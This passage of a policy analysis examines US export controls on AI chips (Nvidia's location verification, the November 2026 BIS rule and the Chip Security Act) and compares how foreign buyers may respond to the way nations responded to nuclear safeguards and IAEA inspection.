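Nvidia also plans physical checks at customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers who do not comply with its new measures.

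A seller can make an inspection visit only if the customer cooperates, though it can stop selling to a customer that refuses. Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer based in Singapore, blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, but that Nvidia had found no proof that it had smuggled chips to China. In November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.

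The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, can do its own inspections. The US can penalise a foreign company for refusing one, but American law cannot give US officials the right to enter a building in Malaysia. Because they need the company's cooperation and at least the host government's tolerance, these inspections are the chip check most like a nuclear inspection. BIS also has very few resources for them.

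The manufacturer's and the government's checks overlap. Results from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can be used in BIS audits, as *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* explains. A buyer that installs the software may therefore also be supplying evidence to the US government.

### The American rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department brought a new export rule into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule relies mainly on information from companies.

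An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule covers data centres worldwide, including in allied countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of computing power. That is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

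The rule can also reach chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre later starts renting that much power to a restricted company, it needs American permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre vets its customers and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, the law firm Katten warns in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

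The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten says the reports are monthly. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one.

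The rule affects governments less directly. Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List. This gives a government a reason to police its own data centres even if it has signed no agreement with Washington. The rule also rescinds an earlier system that sorted countries into tiers and offered a programme to pre-approve foreign data centres. Commerce had never enforced that system.

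### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) in May 2025. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version, H.R. 3447, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes the bill's main provisions as location verification, a study of further safeguards, and a duty on manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

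In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding a version of the bill to the House's annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The text of Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets these deadlines, counted from the day the law is enacted:

- **210 days:** Commerce reports to Congress on the checks it plans to propose and how it would introduce them.
- **270 days:** Commerce publishes proposed regulations.
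- **One year:** Commerce issues a final rule. Covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country must have a mechanism to verify that nobody has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern". This means a country under an American arms embargo or any other that Commerce names.
- **Two years:** Commerce reports on whether stronger mechanisms are needed, and repeats the exercise annually for three years. It can make stronger mechanisms compulsory within two years of completing an assessment.

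The 2025 bill had allowed 180 days for implementation.

#### A choice of checks

Under the amendment, Commerce could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site, location verification by timed messages, or another method it considers reliable. The amendment does not require every chip to report its location, although it is known as a chip-tracking bill. Commerce could also accept periodic statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation it trusts, confirming that all the chips are accounted for. An American company would have to show that it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

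Commerce could vary the checks by region and company. For example, it could accept a written statement from an American cloud company in Malaysia but require audits of a Malaysian one. The amendment does not apply to chips in the United States.

Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies in the supply chain to provide this information. A government worried about surveillance may care more about this record than about the timed messages, which reveal only a rough distance.

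The amendment gives host governments little part in the process. Commerce must explain how its regulations would work in countries whose laws protect data privacy or require data to stay in the country, and must offer flexibility where needed. But the amendment sets out no procedure for asking a government to consent to audits on its territory.

#### Looser duties and the kill-switch clause

Huizenga's amendment gives Commerce more discretion than the committee's bill did. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the committee's version, which required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The amendment requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, so a reluctant department could limit verification by recommending very little.

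The final rule is also less certain to require reporting. It "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a check cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of a prohibited country, or when there is evidence of tampering. Commerce could waive any requirement if it found that the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and met two further conditions. It would have to notify Congress 30 days in advance.

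The amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches (which disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's function. It also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware for location verification.

Supporters can accurately say that under this clause the bill does not require a kill switch, but the clause does not ban one either. Another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, and Commerce would also have to study ways of preventing unauthorised use. A foreign buyer therefore could not rely on the bill as a promise that there will never be a kill switch.

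#### Status in December 2026

The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the defence bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Senate version included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It also included two other bills, one to give Congress more oversight of chip exports and one to make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

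One chamber had included the bill in its draft, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still circulating revised wording in November. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. The White House had discussed the measures with Congress but had not endorsed them by 11 November.

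### China's complaint and Nvidia's reply

In July 2025 Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden ways for outsiders to gain access, in its chips. Transformer links China's concerns to the then-new Chip Security Act. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both would be bad ideas.

Location verification by delay needs neither of these, because the chip only has to prove its identity and reply promptly. But a buyer still has to trust that the software update adding this function adds nothing else. Nvidia's denial was also about chips it had already made, and did not cover changes that a future law might require.

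By November 2026, China had repeatedly denounced the three chip bills as attempts to use trade and technology as weapons. But China is the main target of the controls, so its opposition is weak evidence of how Japan or Malaysia would react to checks on chips they are allowed to buy.

### What the buyers' governments have asked for

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has publicly urged Nvidia to be more open about which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports. In November 2026 he said that data centres in Malaysia would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

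Malaysia had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The disclosures Johari wanted would also help Malaysia's government police its own market. His statements do not show that he would accept American officials inspecting data centres in Malaysia, or an American register of every chip there.

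Singapore has charged three men with fraud in its own courts, in a case reportedly linked to the smuggling of chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The case suggests that Singapore is willing to act against smugglers, but gives little indication of whether it would accept outside inspectors.

The debate in Washington offers even less evidence about the views of India, Japan and the Gulf states, because most of the arguments came from American politicians and companies. Few buyer governments have objected prominently, but that doesn't mean they consent. They may complain in private, especially while they are waiting for export licences, and the details that would matter most to them, such as who carries out an audit, were still undecided.

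Some foreign companies have been more openly unhappy. Nvidia reportedly told overseas cloud providers that at least 51 per cent of their revenue had to come from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the complaint that this "will definitely hurt business". The objection was to losing Chinese customers rather than to revealing where the chips were.

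### Objections from American industry

American trade groups have argued that the checks may not work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a review of whether tracking was technically feasible before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

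Foster says that Nvidia told him something different in private. He recalled company representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review, which first reported the claim. But Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers supports his basic point that the technology exists.

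It is less certain that the system can withstand determined smugglers. One that works for 100,000 GPUs in cooperative data centres may fail when the owner tries to disable it. Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to assess how easily people could tamper with the checks and what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. It would also give the trade groups much of the review they requested, but with a deadline. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together.

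Rehman, by contrast, thinks the checks are too weak. She notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which could give a company time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. She also thinks the deadlines are much too long. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but her point about advance notice is sound. Commerce could address it by writing regulations that make the timing of the periodic audits unpredictable.

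The industry also argues that the checks could drive away foreign buyers. Nvidia worries that customers will lose trust in its products if they associate them with tracking or backdoors. Opponents of the bill add that foreign governments could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which would weaken American influence over AI and leave Washington with fewer chips to track. The companies have sales to lose, so they have reason both to take this risk seriously and to exaggerate it.

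Supporters can reply that Chinese chips were still far behind American ones in quality and quantity when critics made this argument in 2025. Accepting checks might also benefit buyers, because under Huizenga's amendment Commerce could recommend looser export controls for chips that include them. That might make more chips available to countries that now face restrictions.

Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds will provide some evidence about whether customers leave. But the licensing rule took effect only eleven days before Nvidia announced the requirement, so it will be hard to tell whether any fall in sales comes from distrust of tracking or from the difficulty of getting a licence.

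## How far the nuclear experience predicts resistance to chip checks

The nuclear cases suggest how buyers of AI chips might come to resist American checks:

1. Buyers resent a supplier that keeps control over goods they have paid for.
2. They resent it more when the supplier exempts its friends.
3. Competition between suppliers lets them refuse the checks or bargain for lighter ones.
4. Supplier and buyer eventually agree on a neutral inspector.

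Recent events support parts of this argument, but the nuclear record offers little evidence that chip buyers will want a neutral inspector, because few recipients of nuclear exports asked for one.

### Dislike of the supplier's control

Buyers have turned against American products before because of the control built into them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for consumer devices that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have had access to its keys, so European and Asian firms marketed alternatives on privacy and sovereignty grounds. More recently, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried about American control through its software.

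Neither example is very close to location verification. The Clipper chip could have exposed private messages, and a country may need its jets in a crisis where Washington takes a different side. Location verification relies on a timed reply from the chip, which reveals only a rough distance and leaves the chip running. The comparison would be much closer if the Commerce Department required a kill switch in the chips.

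Southeast Asia offers more direct evidence. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced new chip licences for Singapore and four other countries, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government could facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* adds that Singapore had already cooperated with an on-site check at Megaspeed in June 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* quotes Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, as saying "We will comply". His government also promised to tell data centres not to serve US-blacklisted companies.

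Both governments had strong reasons to cooperate while their companies were waiting for licences. CIMB Bank estimated that Malaysia's growth could be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027 if the new rules disrupted data centres for six months and delayed a quarter of the capacity under construction. The two governments may therefore dislike the checks but put up with them because they need the chips.

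Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it would act against companies that used Singapore to evade them. An offer to facilitate checks does not grant a standing right of entry. Israel made a similar distinction when it let Americans visit Dimona but not inspect it.

### Exemptions for American companies

The new licensing rule's exemption for American companies gives foreign buyers a reason to complain about unequal treatment. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says the rule will affect anyone in Singapore who wants to own chips, including telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects, which are meant to give a country its own computing power. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected.

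A country that wants to run its own data centres faces more American control than one that rents from Americans. India objected to a similar imbalance in 1960, when it said safeguards burdened the countries trying to develop an industry.

How the rule was made could add to the complaint. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce imposed the rule without prior notice or public comment. India had similarly objected to how the suppliers began drafting the IAEA's Statute.

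So far, Singapore has asked for better treatment under the American system rather than for equal checks on American data centres. Its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate firms. This is closer to Japan's request for the same treatment as Euratom than to India's demand for universal inspection.

One reason may be that a government can hope to get off the American list by reducing the risk of diversion, whereas good behaviour could not make India a recognised nuclear power under the NPT. The list could also grow. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Washington might look at other markets later.

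### Competition between suppliers

Gheorghe explains in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) why competition weakens a supplier's conditions. Each supplier fears losing the sale, so buyers can get better prices, better products and easier terms of use. Buyers don't need to hold an auction, because a seller negotiating alone with a customer knows the customer could go elsewhere. Great powers can limit this competition by restricting what suppliers sell and attaching safeguards, but this becomes harder as their rivalry intensifies.

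Gheorghe writes about states that want nuclear weapons or the ability to build them quickly. Most chip buyers have commercial aims, but a seller's fear of losing customers works in much the same way in both cases.

India's nuclear purchases show that a buyer with an alternative can win lighter checks, but that a rival's easier terms help only if the rest of its offer is good enough. Canada accepted very light checks at CIRUS because India could have finished the reactor alone. At Tarapur, India turned down a French offer that required no safeguards because the American loan was so favourable.

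Chip buyers had few alternatives to American suppliers. Transformer reported that Huawei was still far behind American companies in quality and scale in 2025. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, is subject to the same export laws. CSIS suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could attract customers by appearing more neutral, but accepts that their products might not be technically better.

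This could change faster than it did in the nuclear trade. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually cooperated on safeguards because neither wanted more nuclear powers. China has no comparable reason to help enforce American chip controls, which are aimed mainly at China. Once Chinese companies can export competitive chips in large numbers, they could sell them without American checks, though perhaps with Chinese conditions.

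### The appeal of a neutral inspector

In the 1960s Washington had to push recipients such as Israel to accept IAEA inspectors, and chip buyers may have even less reason to ask for international inspection. A government that accepts remote checks by Nvidia could find international inspectors more intrusive, even if it trusts them more than it trusts Washington.

### Where the comparison breaks down

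**Remote chip checks need fewer visits than nuclear inspections.** IAEA inspectors have to enter a plant to count fuel, but a server in another country can check a chip's location. This avoids much of the sovereignty objection, but the checks would still treat countries unequally.

Remote checks cannot replace visits completely. CSIS notes that some data centres are disconnected from the internet for security, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A missing reply therefore doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, and someone may have to go and look. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of remote checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building.

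**A company performs the check under American law.** Japan and India negotiated safeguards as governments and could put limits and reservations into a treaty. Nvidia sets its checks as a condition for its customers, and the host government is not a party, so it may have no agreed way to limit what Nvidia gives to the Commerce Department. Some governments may still find a private company easier to accept, because it claims no official powers on their territory.

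**Host governments are usually not the suspects in chip checks.** Nuclear inspectors were checking whether the host country was making a bomb, whereas chip checks are mainly meant to detect smuggling to China. A host government can therefore present chip checks as help in catching criminals. Amir, for example, said that Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question.

Checks on who uses the chips are more awkward. Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. Nobody needed to smuggle those servers into China, so a location check would have missed this. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) makes the same point about a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company or an intermediary with Chinese ties. An inspector would have to look into the data centre's business to tell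 which.

**Chips age quickly.** A data centre that wants to stay competitive must keep buying new models, so the supplier can demand new checks with each purchase. Washington had similar power over India because the Tarapur reactors depended on American fuel, although India could bargain with the plutonium in the used fuel. An old chip is still useful, but it gives its owner much less bargaining power than that plutonium gave India. But frequent purchases also give buyers regular chances to switch suppliers.

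A reactor operator mainly had its own trade secrets to protect, whereas a data centre may hold data from banks, hospitals and foreign governments, all of which could object to inspectors or to software that reports to Nvidia. The timing check doesn't expose this data, but CSIS warns that a chip that "calls home" gives attackers another way in.

One partial solution is to let countries request boundaries around secret processes, as Japan could under its 1977 safeguards agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes something similar for data centres, with joint monitoring of the entrances that chips pass through. International inspectors could also install cameras, preferably with a view of the chips. The cameras would show whether anyone had removed chips, but not what customers were doing with them.

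### Whether an international body could take over

No intergovernmental body appears to have been ready to take over chip checks in late 2026. The IAEA has inspectors, but its mandate covers nuclear energy. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body for advanced AI that would set standards and verify compliance. Singapore, Canada and Germany signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

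The statement was about AI models rather than exported chips, so it did not propose a replacement for American chip checks. Even if the body existed, it would need Washington's agreement to replace those checks, just as the IAEA needed it to replace American nuclear inspectors.

The United States also had IAEA safeguards rules to apply when it handed over its nuclear inspections. No equivalent rules exist for chip exports, which Hoefer complained in 2025 were no longer governed by "clear, multilateral standards".

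Several published proposals would create a body of this kind, though most are more concerned with how countries use chips than with smuggling:

- **An International AI Agency.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes this agency alongside a Secure Chips Agreement. Inspectors would visit only the largest groups of chips, and might check randomly chosen racks for signs that someone had tampered with remote monitoring. This would limit the risk to trade secrets. But the proposal treats inspections as a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement of the early 1970s. Data centres would probably replace their chips several times in that period.
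- **A global computing regime.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would combine identity checks on cloud customers, reports from tamper-resistant chips and audits of data centres. It cites the IAEA's success in detecting undeclared nuclear work in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. North Korea is a mixed precedent, because it left the NPT and built nuclear weapons anyway.
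- **A treaty against superintelligence.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict large-scale AI training. If its international body could not verify that chips were complying, their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors might stay to make sure. This would be far more intrusive than the current American checks. It would be fairer in one respect, because a supplier that joined would have to accept checks on its own chips.

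*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the design of data centres, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to make sure they have no hidden rooms full of chips. But the paper warns that developers can increasingly spread AI training across many smaller sites, which would make inspections of large data centres less useful.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The same paper quotes Brundage and colleagues as saying that the strictest auditing is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Such auditing would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group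 of engineers working on technology that could make an AI slowdown possible.

American checks might help a future inspection body get started. Rehman argues that the Commerce Department's proposed records of chip locations and users could later help to verify a treaty. The IAEA likewise needed an inventory of American supplies before it could take over inspections in Japan. But a government that distrusts Washington might not accept American records as a neutral starting point.

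### An Indonesian data centre

Suppose an Indonesian company runs a data centre near Jakarta with 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Its customers include local banks, an Indonesian ministry and a Chinese games company that rents 1,000 of the GPUs. Indonesia has a long tradition of non-alignment, and in 1960 it joined India in proposing largely voluntary IAEA safeguards.

Nvidia requires the company to install Fleet Intelligence. The software's replies show that the chips are somewhere around Jakarta, and Commerce can use them in an audit. But the location check does not flag the Chinese customer, even though 1,000 H100s is enough to require a licence under the new American rule.

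American officials could learn more by visiting and asking for customer records. In March 2026 the US government was considering requiring such visits for orders of 200,000 chips or more, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report. The Jakarta data centre would be well below that threshold, but the Commerce Department could still ask to visit.

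An international body might count the chips and monitor the entrances. If it copied the IAEA's rules, Indonesia could refuse individual inspectors, and the body could not freely share its findings with Washington. It would need a broader mandate to examine the Chinese company's rental, and other countries might not consider it a violation.

| Question | Nvidia's location checks | US government visits | International inspection on the IAEA's model |
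|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains access? | Nvidia, remotely | US officials, with local cooperation | Inspectors whom Indonesia could refuse individually |
| Who sees the results? | Nvidia, and Commerce in an audit | Commerce | The international body, with limits on sharing |
| Who is exempt? | American cloud companies | Data centres in the United States | States that stay outside, or that the rules exempt |
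| What does Indonesia receive? | Continued access to Nvidia chips | Access to chips, perhaps with easier licensing | A say in the rules, and chips if suppliers agree |
| Can it buy elsewhere? | Yes, but with few comparable choices | Yes, but with few comparable choices | Only if a capable supplier stays outside |

Indonesia would probably find Nvidia's checks the easiest to accept, since they require no foreign officials and no treaty. An international body would better protect Indonesia against American misuse of the results, but Indonesia would have to admit inspectors. That would be worthwhile only if Indonesia also got more reliable access to chips, or if American data centres were inspected too.

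### Four predictions

Congress may soon test how buyers respond by passing new chip-export rules. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip-export bills that lawmakers wanted in the defence bill. Four predictions follow from the nuclear cases and the early response to chip checks.

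**Most governments allowed to buy AI chips will tolerate checks that reveal only where the chips are. They will object more to checks on who uses the chips and for what.** This is an inference from Singapore's and Malaysia's cooperation and from the confidential data that data centres hold. CSIS is more pessimistic, arguing that even limited tracking could damage trust in American chips. The prediction would look wrong if a government such as Malaysia's banned location software but let data centres give their customer records to the US Commerce Department.

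**If Washington exempts some countries or companies, other buyers will ask for the same exemption first and for checks on American data centres only later, if at all.** This is also an inference. Japan asked for the same treatment as Euratom after failing to win equality with the nuclear powers, and Singapore has already sought trusted access. The prediction would be weaker if several buyer governments turned down an exemption and demanded inspections of American data centres.

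**If a rival can supply comparable chips in large numbers, Washington or its companies will have to ease the checks or lose customers.** This prediction has the most published support. Gheorghe finds that competition gives nuclear buyers better terms of use, and CSIS expects some chip buyers to look for more neutral suppliers. The prediction would be wrong if good Chinese chips became widely available and most buyers still chose American chips with the same checks, without a lower price or anything else in return.

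**If an international body takes over chip checks, the United States or another supplier will probably have led the change, and some buyers will resist it.** This prediction, which the proposals for international verification do not include, is an inference from the American push for IAEA inspections and the recipients' doubts about them. The 21-country statement is some evidence against it, because Singapore and other chip buyers supported considering a new body before the United States did. The evidence would be stronger if a group of buyer governments offered their own data centres for international inspection and asked a reluctant United States to give up its checks in return.
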